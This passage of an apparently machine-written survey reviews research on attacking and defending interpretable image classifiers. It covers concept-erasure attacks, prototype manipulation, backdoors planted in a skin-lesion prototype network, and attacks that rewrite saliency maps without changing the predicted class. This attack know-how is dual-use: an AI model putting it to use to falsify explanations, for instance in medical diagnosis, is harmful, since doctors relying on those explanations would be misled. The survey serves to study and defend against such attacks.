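In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) searched for image changes within an L-infinity budget that would alter the concepts a model reported but not its predicted class. They tried erasing reported concepts, introducing new ones, and doing both at once, which they called confounding. They used 500 test images from each dataset, leaving out those for which the model predicted the wrong class or too many wrong concepts.

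They also compared three ways of training the model. Sequential training fits the concepts first and then the classifier, while joint training fits both together. Hybrid training fits only the concepts for the first half of training, then both together. The table gives the results for birds. Introduced concepts are given as a percentage of the number originally reported. Overlap is the number of concepts the model reported both before and after the attack, divided by the number it reported at either time.

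| Training | Concepts erased | Concepts introduced | Overlap after confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 66% | 33% | 0.20 |
| Sequential | 56% | 30% | 0.23 |
| Hybrid | 59% | 31% | 0.25 |
| Joint, adversarial | 32% | 13% | 0.49 |
| Hybrid, adversarial | 23% | 23% | 0.54 |

An ordinary attack that did not target the concepts erased only 1% of them in the jointly trained model, so a standard robustness test could miss this weakness. Sinha and colleagues suspect that joint training makes the weakness worse by tying concepts to the class through spurious correlations.

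Their defence is adversarial training with perturbations that target the concept scores instead of the class. On knee X-rays, where the concepts are signs of arthritis, it reduced successful erasures from 54% to 1% for hybrid training. The protection was much weaker for birds, though it still more than halved the erasure rate. The version that protected better against erasure was also less effective against introduction.

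False concepts matter more in medicine than in bird identification. Sinha and colleagues give the example of an attack that raises the score for bone spurs but leaves the overall severity grade unchanged. A doctor who trusted the explanation might prescribe treatment for a problem the patient does not have.

### A head that matches a stomach

Prototype networks have a similar weakness. Hoffmann and colleagues took a prototype that matched a bird's head and searched for a perturbation that would make it match the stomach instead. Their attack used 40 steps of projected gradient descent at a budget of 8/255. It raised the prototype's average similarity to the new region and lowered its similarity to the old one. The network still identified the species correctly, but its explanation paired a head with a stomach, often with very high similarity.

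To measure how often this works, they took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes to another region. They counted an attack as successful if any of the five moved, which is generous to the attacker. They then repeated the test on networks trained with one-step adversarial training.

| Network | Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Photographs with a moved prototype |
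|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

The ordinary networks had no robust accuracy, so the prototype structure did not protect the species prediction either. Adversarial training made the matches much harder to move, even though it was designed to protect only that prediction. It also lowered standard accuracy by about 20 points, far more than the average loss of 7.6 points that Bunzel found for defended CIFAR-10 models. Some of this loss may come from the short training or the small differences between bird species.

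The explanations can also mislead without an attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files, a change people barely notice. Three prototype networks scored 80% to 82% on test photographs compressed in the same way, but only 45% to 50% on the originals. The networks had learned to use compression as a clue to the species. The explanations did not reveal this, because a matched pair of patches shows where two pictures are similar to the network but not in what respect. Compressing half of all training images at random brought accuracy on both sets of test photographs to between 74% and 78%.

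### Car parts as bird prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek altered the model instead of the photograph. They trained ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer, to identify birds. They then replaced each bird prototype, a stored vector, with the most similar vector from a collection of car photographs, and fine-tuned the network. Accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.7% in one version of the network, from 86.1% to 83.6% in another, and from 84.5% to 77.8% in the third.

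One altered network identified a least auklet mainly because its eye resembled a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4. Other matches look more reasonable, such as a black wing paired with a black car door. Baniecki and Biecek warn that people tend to find a resemblance between two patches once they know that a network has matched them.

This experiment shows that high accuracy is no evidence of meaningful prototypes, though it does not show that ordinary prototype networks use meaningless ones. The reason may be that the network compares each photograph with about 2,000 prototypes. That many similarity scores could give the final layer enough information to identify the species, whatever the prototypes depict.

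Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, another prototype network, which they trained to separate benign from malignant skin lesions. After fine-tuning, a small patch in the corner of an image could reverse the diagnosis without showing up in the explanation. The most successful disguised backdoor reversed 91.0% of diagnoses and reduced accuracy on images without the patch by only 0.1 points. Unlike adversarial examples, these attacks require control over training.

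Baniecki and Biecek recommend concept bottleneck models for secure applications, because an attacker cannot swap labelled concepts for car parts. They knew of no backdoor attacks on these models, but Sinha and Zhang describe one from 2024, in which a chosen combination of concepts triggers a particular prediction.

### Do concept bottlenecks protect the class?

Earlier studies seemed to disagree about whether concept bottlenecks make models more robust to attacks. Rasheed and colleagues reported in 2024 that the bottlenecks improved accuracy under weak and moderate attacks, whereas Sinha and colleagues had found them fragile. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to explain the difference using an image generator that draws birds. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a code for 15 named concepts, then turns that code into a picture. An attacker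 can change either the random numbers or the concept code, but the classifiers receive only the resulting picture.

The table compares a concept bottleneck with an ordinary classifier built on the same ResNet-50. Both start at 100% accuracy because Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures on which the two classifiers agreed and treated their shared answer as correct.

| What the attacker changes | Budget | Accuracy of ordinary classifier | Accuracy of concept bottleneck |
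|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Random numbers | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Concept code | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
| Concept code | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

The bottleneck did better when the attack changed the random numbers and worse when it changed the concept code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck filters out some irrelevant variation but adds a new point of attack.

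The second half of this conclusion needs some care because the attack changed the generator's concept code, not the classifier's own concept layer. It also greatly reduced the accuracy of the ordinary classifier, which has no such layer. Changing the code can also change which bird the image shows, so if the generator gives an auklet a hooked bill, a classifier that changes its answer may be right to do so. The results suggest that a bottleneck is more sensitive to the traits it has to rely on, at least at the smaller budget. The three-point difference at the larger budget could easily be chance.

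The bottleneck's advantage against changes to the random numbers also disappeared when the changes were random instead of chosen by an attacker. The bottleneck then changed its answer slightly more often than the ordinary classifier at all five sizes tested, but none of these differences was significant after correction for multiple tests.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the earlier studies disagreed because they measured different things. Rasheed and colleagues measured whether an attack changed the predicted class, and Sinha and colleagues measured whether it changed the concepts when the class stayed the same. Both results can be true of the same model, as when it no longer detects the auklet's white belly but still ranks auklet above albatross. The explanation is convincing, although the new experiments did not repeat either study.

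Vulnerability also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues took a dataset of ten everyday object classes and added ten more that were either similar or dissimilar to the originals. At one size of random change, the ordinary classifier never changed its answer with the original classes, but it changed 0.6% of its answers with the dissimilar additions and 9.9% with the similar ones. This supports the earlier evidence that how crowded the classes are matters more than how many there are. With the similar additions, the bottleneck changed fewer answers than the ordinary classifier when both used ResNet-50 (7.4% against 9.9%), but more when both used DenseNet-161 (12.2% against 9.1%).

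### Strengthening the step from concepts to class

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, calculated how far the concept scores must move before the class changes. For a linear classifier with two classes, the smallest L2 distance is the winning class's lead divided by the length of the difference between the two weight vectors. In the auklet example, the lead is 1.6 and the difference is (1, −1, −2, 2), which has length √10, so the distance is 0.51.

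At that point the scores are 0.96 for black wings, 0.64 for white belly, 0.58 for short bill and 0.42 for hooked bill. Just beyond it, the model predicts "albatross". If the model reports concepts that score at least 0.5, it still reports black wings, a white belly and a short bill, but no hooked bill. The attack can therefore change the predicted species without changing the reported concepts, which is the reverse of an erasure attack.

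Sridhar found an average distance of 0.46 for a bottleneck trained on 15 bird species. A defence called SPECTRA adds a training penalty for small distances. At the recommended strength, the reported distance rose to 14.30 and accuracy fell from 72.2% to 70.2%. The abstract gives a distance of over 4,200 with an accuracy loss of 2.2%, but in the detailed results accuracy at that distance is 61.6%.

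A distance of 4,200 is also impossible. The model has 312 concepts with scores from 0 to 1, so two sets of scores can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If the model gives two photographs different answers, the line between their scores must cross a boundary, which is therefore at most 17.7 from either one. The reported distances are not a reliable measure of robustness.

This kind of defence has a more basic limit. SPECTRA computes its penalty from the annotated concepts and the classifier's weights, so it does not train the recognition network to resist attacks. If that network has Lipschitz constant K, an attacker who needs to move the concept scores by 0.51 must change the pixels by at least 0.51/K. This minimum is a useful guarantee when K = 1, but it is only about 0.005 when K = 100.

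Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, studied a design whose final step cannot amplify an error. A recognition network gives probabilities for attributes such as bill length, and a second model supplies the probability of each class for every combination of attributes:

P(y | x) = Σ over a of P(a | x) · P(y | a).

Here a is a combination of attributes, and the model treats the attributes as independent given the image. The output is a weighted average, so an attack cannot shift the class probabilities by more than it shifts the attribute probabilities. If an attack lowers the probability of a short bill from 0.9 to 0.4 and leaves the other attributes unchanged, no species' probability can change by more than 0.5. But this is only an upper limit, and gives little protection if the recognition network is easy to fool.

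Chen and Zhao then made the final step tolerate some errors. If every pair of classes differs in at least d attributes, a combination with up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, is still closest to the correct class. Their improved model counts these combinations as evidence for that class. They tested it on images of five handwritten digits, where each digit is an attribute and the class is their sum. When an attack targeted one digit with a budget of 0.11, the improved model stayed above 80% accuracy, while the original fell below 40%.

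This kind of tolerance directly reduces breadth. Seven yes-or-no attributes can distinguish 128 species if every combination counts as a species, but at most 16 if every two species must differ in at least three attributes. Chen and Zhao kept their classes far enough apart by leaving out many combinations. A designer who wants both breadth and tolerance needs more attributes, and the recognition network must identify each additional one correctly.

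Attacking one attribute can also cause errors in others, as it did on traffic signs, where every diamond-shaped sign was white. The classes differed in so few attributes that the model could tolerate only one error, so the improved model lost its advantage over the original. Adversarial training of the recognition network reduced the spread of errors and made both models more robust. The problem could be much worse for birds, since only a fifth of the reported concepts were the same before and after Sinha and colleagues' confounding attack.

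### Strengthening the step from image to concepts

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, had already located the main weakness. They examined models of the form

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θ_k(x)h_k(x),

where each h is a concept score computed from the image and each θ is the weight given to that concept. The designers had measured stability by dividing the change in the weights by the change in the concept scores. A prototype network with fixed weights gets a perfect result on this measure, however easily its concept scores change.

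Zheng and colleagues attacked the concept scores directly, using handwritten digits and L-infinity perturbations of at most 0.3. In one example, a prototype network matched a "2" to a stored "2" at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, the closest prototype was a "0" at a distance of 0.94, but the network still classified the image as a "2". In another type of self-explaining model, the attack gave digits concept scores like those of a different digit, while the weights hardly changed.

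An interpretable structure therefore does not make a model robust by itself. The mapping from the image to the concepts or prototypes has to be robust, and adversarial training of that mapping gave the clearest improvements in the experiments on birds, X-rays and traffic signs. Protecting the predicted class also requires a final step whose output does not change because of small errors in the concepts.

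The explanation might be false even if the mapping is robust. Sinha and Zhang describe models that still scored a bird's concepts after researchers had covered the relevant part of the picture. A "white belly" score that stays the same under attack is of little use if the network did not use the part of the image showing the belly.

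## What makes explanations stable or easy to alter

Most image classifiers have no named concepts or prototypes to inspect, so researchers usually explain a prediction by computing an attribution map afterwards. Many attribution methods start from the input gradient. As with concept scores, a small change to an image can alter the map without changing the predicted class.

### Gradient maps and integrated gradients

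An attack on the predicted class follows the gradient of the loss, whereas an explanation normally uses the gradient of the predicted class's score, S(x). The simplest map gives pixel value j the importance

I_j(x) = |∂S/∂x_j| / Σ_i |∂S/∂x_i|.

Dividing by the total keeps only relative importance, which is what a viewer sees in a heatmap.

The gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change. Suppose a model has one input and the score is S(x) = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the whole reason that the score is 1 and not 0. Integrated gradients avoids this problem, called saturation, by comparing the image with a baseline b, such as a black image, and averaging the gradient along the straight line between them:

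IG_j(x) = (x_j − b_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + t(x − b))/∂x_j dt.

With b = 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Its average, 0.5, times the distance of 2 gives an importance of 1. In general, the importances add up to S(x) − S(b). The choice of baseline matters because a pixel that equals the baseline always gets an importance of zero, as every black pixel does when the baseline is black.

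### Changing the map but not the prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, framed attacks on explanations as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ, within an L-infinity limit, that makes the explanation map of x + δ as different as possible from that of x without changing the predicted class. One version reduces the importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrates importance in a region the attacker chose.

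The map is itself a gradient, so the search requires a second derivative. Networks built from ReLUs are piecewise linear, so their second derivative is zero almost everywhere. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search, then tested the resulting images on the original network. On 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, they found that such perturbations could drastically change gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT explanations.

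They also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by scoring how much each training image affected it. A one-step attack on a classifier of roses and sunflowers lowered the scores of the three most influential training images, so the weakness is not limited to heatmaps.

An attacker can even choose the whole map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, took a target map h* and minimised

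‖h(x + δ) − h*‖² + γ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the explanation, g is the network's full list of outputs, and γ sets how strictly the outputs must stay the same. In one example, a photograph of a dog received the explanation of a photograph of a cat. In another, the map spelled out a sentence announcing that someone had manipulated it. They tested six explanation methods on 100 ImageNet images each. No image changed class, and the outputs typically moved by only about 0.001. Checking the class probabilities would therefore not reveal the attack.

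### Curvature

The gradient at an image is perpendicular to the surface of images that have the same score. If that surface bends sharply, a short move along it turns the gradient a long way while the score stays constant. Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on this turning for networks that use softplus units, a smooth version of the ReLU:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz)).

The sharpness β controls how closely the unit resembles a ReLU. Let n(p) be the gradient at image p, scaled to length 1, and let q be a nearby image with the same score. Then

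‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, q) ≤ βC · d(p, q).

Here λ_max is the largest curvature of the surface near p, d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the two images, and C depends on the network's weights. The theorem also requires that the gradient not get too close to zero anywhere in the region. On a strongly curved surface, d(p, q) can be much longer than the straight line between the images, so two images that look the same may still have very different maps.

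A single softplus unit shows how sharpness affects the gradient, which is 1/(1 + e^(−βz)) for input z and sharpness β. Moving the input from −0.02 to 0.02 changes the gradient from about 0.12 to 0.88 when β is 100, but only from about 0.495 to 0.505 when β is 1. The output rises by 0.02 in both cases. With a ReLU, the gradient would jump from 0 to 1 however small the move across zero.

Two softplus units are enough to attack an explanation. If the score is softplus(x₁) + softplus(x₂), swapping the values of the two pixels leaves the score unchanged.

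| Sharpness β | Gradient at (0.02, −0.02) | Gradient at (−0.02, 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | (0.88, 0.12) | (0.12, 0.88) |
| 1 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

The first pixel starts out clearly more important and the second ends up clearly more important when sharpness is high, but the two stay about equally important when it is low.

The stability of an explanation depends on the network's weights as well as its activation function. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) shows that, for a network with one unit and weight vector w, the gradient changes by at most the unit's greatest curvature times ‖w‖² times the distance the image moves. The greatest curvature of a softplus unit is β/4, so the limits in the example are 1 and 0.01, close to the actual changes of 0.76 and 0.01. Doubling the weights quadruples the limit, so a smooth activation function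 does not guarantee stable maps if training makes the weights large.

### Smoothing the map afterwards

These results suggest a defence that takes little computation. Dombrowski and colleagues kept the ReLU network for predictions but computed the explanation from a copy with softplus units and β around 1. This largely undid the manipulation, and the smoothed maps were still harder to manipulate when the attack targeted them directly.

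SmoothGrad, an older method, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. For a one-layer network and a suitable bell-shaped noise distribution, this gives the same result as replacing ReLU with softplus. At an input of −0.02, a ReLU has gradient 0, but noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8 pushes slightly less than half of the copies above zero, where the gradient is 1. The average gradient is therefore about 0.495, the same as for a softplus unit with β = 1. The softplus network needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for each of the noisy copies, usually 10 to 50 of them.

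Smoothing can also provide a guarantee. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, studied how many of a map's K most important pixels must stay in the top K after any attack within an L2 budget ρ. Scale the map to lie between 0 and 1, average it over noise with standard deviation σ, and let h_i be the i-th largest value of the result. Ignoring sampling error, at least i of the top K pixels survive if

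Φ( Φ⁻¹(h_i) − 2ρ/σ ) ≥ h_(2K−i),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose K is 1,000 and the budget is a quarter of σ. If the 600th largest value is 0.90, the left side is 0.78. At least 600 of the top 1,000 pixels then survive, provided the 1,400th largest value is no more than 0.78.

Sampling error makes this harder in practice. With 50 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, sampling error alone requires a gap of at least 0.79 between the two values, so Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies. Ordinary SmoothGrad still gave no useful guarantee, so they set the highest-ranked pixels in each noisy copy to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. This solved the problem, but it discards most of the information about how important each pixel was. One of their main tests used an L2 budget of only 0.03, far below the 0.5 that RobustBench allows on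 the much smaller CIFAR-10 images.

### Why robust networks have clearer gradients

Tsipras and colleagues noticed that the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more like the object in the picture, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Researchers have since proposed three geometric explanations.

In Ilyas and colleagues' analysis of adversarial training as a prior, the gradient turns towards the line joining the two class means. Their theorem covers the worst case, where the means lie in whichever direction makes the angle between the gradient and this line largest. With the feature variances from the earlier example, this worst-case angle falls from 79 to 32 degrees. The difference between two class means often has visible structure in simple images, but for photographs with varied poses and backgrounds it may be mostly a blur.

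Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, compared the gradient with the image itself. They defined alignment as

α(x) = |⟨x, ∇S(x)⟩| / ‖∇S(x)‖,

which is the length of the image's projection onto the gradient. For a linear classifier with score ⟨x, w⟩, the gradient is w, and the distance from x to the decision boundary is |⟨x, w⟩|/‖w‖. Alignment and robustness are then the same number. A similar identity holds for ReLU networks without constant terms, if one uses the difference between the two leading class scores and estimates robustness from a linear approximation.

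Across real networks trained with different penalties on the size of the loss gradient, median alignment rose with median robustness on ImageNet. On MNIST it also rose, but then levelled off. The relationship was much weaker for individual images, because deep networks are not linear.

Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that high alignment does not by itself make a map meaningful. Alignment depends on the colour representation, and black pixels with the value 0 contribute nothing to the projection. The linear case also shows how little alignment may imply. A linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so the gradient cannot depict the particular dog in a photograph, however robust the classifier is.

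The third explanation concerns the decision boundary. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one. The gradient at an image is perpendicular to the boundary the network would have if the same linear function continued outside the region, but the real boundary may lie elsewhere. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, argue that robust networks have smoother boundaries, so the gradient at an image is closer to the true perpendicular, or normal, of the nearest boundary. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, it differs from the gradient at the nearest boundary point by at most λ times the distance to that point.

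For an ordinary ImageNet network, the average difference between the two gradients was 8.48. It was 0.41 for a network trained against L2 attacks, and 2.25 and 1.61 for two trained against L-infinity attacks. These figures exaggerate the improvement in direction, because adversarial training makes gradients shorter as well as straighter. The researchers cannot have scaled the gradients to length 1, since two vectors of that length can be at most 2 apart. Closeness to the boundary's gradient correlated moderately with how well the map picked out the labelled object on two measures (0.40 and 0.46), but the correlation was near zero or negative on two others.

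Wang and colleagues tested the boundary explanation by using adversarial attacks to find the nearest point on the decision boundary, which then served as the baseline for integrated gradients. This made the maps sharper and more focused on the object, even for ordinary networks. Changing only the explanation method therefore recovers some of the apparent advantage of robust networks, so part of that advantage comes from where the gradient is measured.

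### Penalising the wrong reasons

Training can also act on the explanation directly. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, had people mark the parts of an input that should not affect the answer. Let A_nd be 1 if value d of example n is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and let p_nk be the model's probability for class k. The training loss is

classification loss + λ₁ · Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk )² + λ₂ · ‖θ‖².

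The middle term penalises large gradients in the marked places. Ross chose not to reward large gradients in relevant places, because even a relevant pixel should have a small gradient when the image is far from the decision boundary.

If nobody knows which features are irrelevant, one can train a model, mark the features with the largest gradients, and train another model with a penalty for large gradients on those features. Repeating this produces several models with similar accuracy but different reasons for their predictions, and an expert can choose among them. If every feature is marked, the penalty discourages all large gradients. Ross found that models trained this way resisted attacks about as well as, or better than, adversarially trained models, though his tests predate today's stronger standard attacks.

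A small gradient does not prove that a model ignores a feature. In the saturation example, S(x) = min(x, 1) depends on x, but its gradient at x = 2 is zero, so the penalty there would be zero even if a person had marked x as irrelevant. A model could therefore incur no penalty on its training data and still depend on the marked region.

In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined such a penalty with adversarial training. Their method uses Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from a convolutional layer's activations and their gradients. One part of the loss penalises changes in the predictions and the heatmap under attack. Another compares the heatmap with a reference mask, and a third is applied to blends of images from the same class.

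The mask is a greyscale copy of the photograph, so people don't have to mark each image. But it treats brightness as importance, which means a white sky would count for more than a black cat. The method therefore tests a very rough substitute for human judgement.

They compared the method with ordinary training and six other methods on eight image collections. Under ten steps of projected gradient descent with an L-infinity budget of 0.02, its accuracy was 98.23% on Caltech101, against 77.43% for the best alternative, and 55.66% on LabelMe, against 7.31%. Its standard accuracy was similar to that of the other methods. However, the main comparison did not include standard adversarial training, so the explanation terms may account for only part of the improvement.

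Two measures of explanation quality gave opposite results. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the class's probability after removing the highlighted pixels (higher is better), and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those pixels (lower is better). Compared with ordinary training, the new method improved comprehensiveness on seven of the eight collections but worsened sufficiency on seven. On photographs from one wildlife camera, comprehensiveness improved from 54.50 to 86.47 while sufficiency worsened from 26.32 to 51.28, so the prediction depended more on the highlighted pixels but was less well supported by them alone.

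A broader comparison, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), also found that plausible explanation maps and robust models do not always occur together. Training objectives that constrain the map made it look more sensible, but the largest gains in robustness to misleading shortcuts came mainly from a different objective. No approach consistently made the explanations more faithful.

### Smoothing features during training

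Bhusal and colleagues changed the network instead of penalising its map. After the first block of layers, they inserted a filter that blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred channels and adds the result to the original features. They then trained the network adversarially.

The Gini index measures sparsity and is higher when a few pixels have most of the importance. There are two measures of stability. One compares maps before and after adding random noise to the image. The other, relative output stability, compares the change in the map with the change in the network's outputs, and lower values are better. The table gives results for plain gradient maps. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and ImageNette contains ten ImageNet classes.

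| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Relative output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | Relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette | Relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

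Adversarial training made the maps sparser and more stable under random noise, and smoothing made them even more stable. Adversarial training worsened relative output stability, but smoothing reversed most of the decline on two datasets and almost none of it on CIFAR-10. Replacing the Gaussian blur with a mean or median filter gave better values than ordinary training on ImageNette.

The worse values for relative output stability are hard to interpret. Adversarial training makes a network's outputs change less, so the ratio of the map's change to the outputs' change can rise even if the map has become steadier. Standard accuracy on ImageNette also fell, from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and to 66.6% with smoothing.

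Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether each map gave them enough information to understand the decision. On a five-point scale, the average was 2.08 for ordinary networks, 2.99 for adversarially trained ones and 3.33 with smoothing. Average trust in the classification was 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14 respectively. When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58% preferred the smoothed version. They had no way to know what the networks had used, so these ratings measure how convincing the maps are.

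### Learning rates and attention maps

Stable attribution maps may not need special training. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) obtained them from ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a large learning rate.

Large learning rates favour flatter solutions. Suppose the loss has curvature c as one parameter varies. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηc, so the distance grows if c exceeds 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, training can settle where the curvature is as high as 200, but with a rate of 0.1 the limit is 20.

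That flatness concerns changes in the parameters, whereas a map depends on changes in the image. The two are related because a layer multiplies its input by its weights, so a change in either alters the product. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that a larger learning rate also limits curvature with respect to the image, assuming, among other things, that training is close to convergence and the loss is smooth.

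The sensitivity score is roughly the largest distance an attacker can create between two maps scaled to length 1, with a penalty for changing the outputs. Ignoring the penalty, a score of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of 36 degrees between the two maps, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. The table shows results on ImageNette for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

| Training method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | Transformer accuracy | Transformer sensitivity |
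|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Smooth units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth units added after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

The large learning rate matched the gradient penalty's stability with about a quarter of the computation. Adversarial training also reduced sensitivity, although Levine and colleagues observed that it did not make maps robust. The two groups used different networks, attacks and measures, so adversarial training probably helps protect maps in some settings, but not reliably.

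The last row shows that stability scores can be misleading. Replacing the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50 made its maps almost impossible to alter, but reduced the network's accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Researchers can avoid this loss by using a smoothed copy only for the explanation and keeping the original network for predictions. But the map then describes the copy, which may behave quite differently from the original.

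The benefit of large learning rates often does not extend to attention maps, which many people use to explain transformers. An attention layer scores the patches of an image, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The map displays these weights. If an attack changes the scores of two patches from (0.1, −0.1) to (−0.1, 0.1), the weights change from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55. If the layer's parameters make the scores 20 times larger, the same attack changes the weights from 0.98 and 0.02 to 0.02 and 0.98.

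Large learning rates tend to increase those parameters, which allows attention to concentrate on fewer patches. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that the more concentrated attention can become, the further an attacker can move it. Replacing softmax with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to 1 restored the benefit, but only with a suitable activation function. That change also prevents reuse of pretrained weights, and the experiments covered only small datasets and networks trained from scratch.

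### Stability is not faithfulness

A map that highlights the centre of every image is perfectly stable and explains nothing. Stability measures how little a map changes, while faithfulness requires a comparison with the model's behaviour. One common measure of faithfulness, given in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), is infidelity:

E[ ( I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ],

where φ is the map and I is a random change to the image. The map predicts that removing I will lower the output by I · φ, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction.

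Smoothing can make an explanation map both more stable and more faithful. For a ReLU with an input of 0.02, the gradient is 1 and a smoothed map gives about 0.5. For changes of +1 and −1, infidelity is 0.48 for the gradient and 0.24 for the smoothed value, because the smoothed value reflects the flat part below zero. For changes of ±0.01, the gradient is exactly right and the smoothed value predicts only about half the actual change. Which map is more faithful therefore depends on the size of the change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports a proof that, under certain conditions, smoothing makes a map more stable without increasing infidelity.

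*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that using a different measure can reverse the ranking of two explanations. The conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency in explanation-guided training is one example. A claim that one method is more faithful than another therefore means little without naming the measure.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones, because without robustness several conflicting interpretations may fit the same behaviour. This is reasonable when the model's reasoning is stable. But if a small change makes the model rely on a different pixel, as in the example with two softplus units, a faithful gradient map has to change too.

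### The network or the explanation method

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that common stability tests attribute the network's own instability to the explanation method. The tests treat two images as similar if they look alike or have similar pixel values. But a network may respond to them quite differently, and accurate explanations would then differ too.

Their alternative also requires the score for the predicted class to be similar. For each image, they trained a generator to produce variants that met this condition, then measured the average change in the map. They compared well-trained networks with deliberately undertrained ones, such as two CIFAR-10 networks with accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. Their measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both kinds of network, whereas an older measure placed integrated gradients last for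 the well-trained CIFAR-10 network but fourth for the undertrained one.

The objection is sound, but two images can get similar scores for different reasons. The two images in the softplus example have identical scores, yet the network's sensitivity to each pixel is reversed. Dombrowski and colleagues kept every output almost constant, so their manipulated images would count as similar to the originals under the new definition if the pixel changes were small enough. The new measure probably reduces the network's influence on the result without removing it. It also averages over generated images, so it could miss a rare variant that an attacker would find.

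Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad ranked second for stability but last for fidelity. They measured fidelity by removing random sets of pixels and comparing the change in output with the total importance the explanation assigned to those pixels. They ask whether the two properties trade off, and the theoretical result on smoothing shows that they don't have to. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to choose a method by its stability alone.

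### Fragile features and meaningful explanations

As part of their argument for human priors, Ilyas and colleagues claim that no explanation can be both faithful to a model and meaningful to people while the model relies on non-robust features.

The claim is convincing for explanations that describe the pattern a model uses, but an attribution map usually shows only where the evidence is. For example, a network might identify a dog from a texture in its fur that people cannot see. A map that highlights the fur meets both requirements in a weak sense, because it is correct about the location and makes sense to a viewer. However, the viewer may wrongly conclude that the network recognised the dog's shape.

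Bhusal and colleagues' results give the claim some support. Adversarial training, which discourages the use of fragile features, considerably raised people's ratings of the maps. On CIFAR-10, it also improved a faithfulness score based on removing the most important pixels, from 0.20 to 0.23 for gradient maps and from 0.42 to 0.49 for integrated gradients, but on Fashion-MNIST both kinds of map scored 0.01 lower. These scores come from different networks, and one network may lose accuracy faster than another when pixels are missing, even if their maps are equally faithful.
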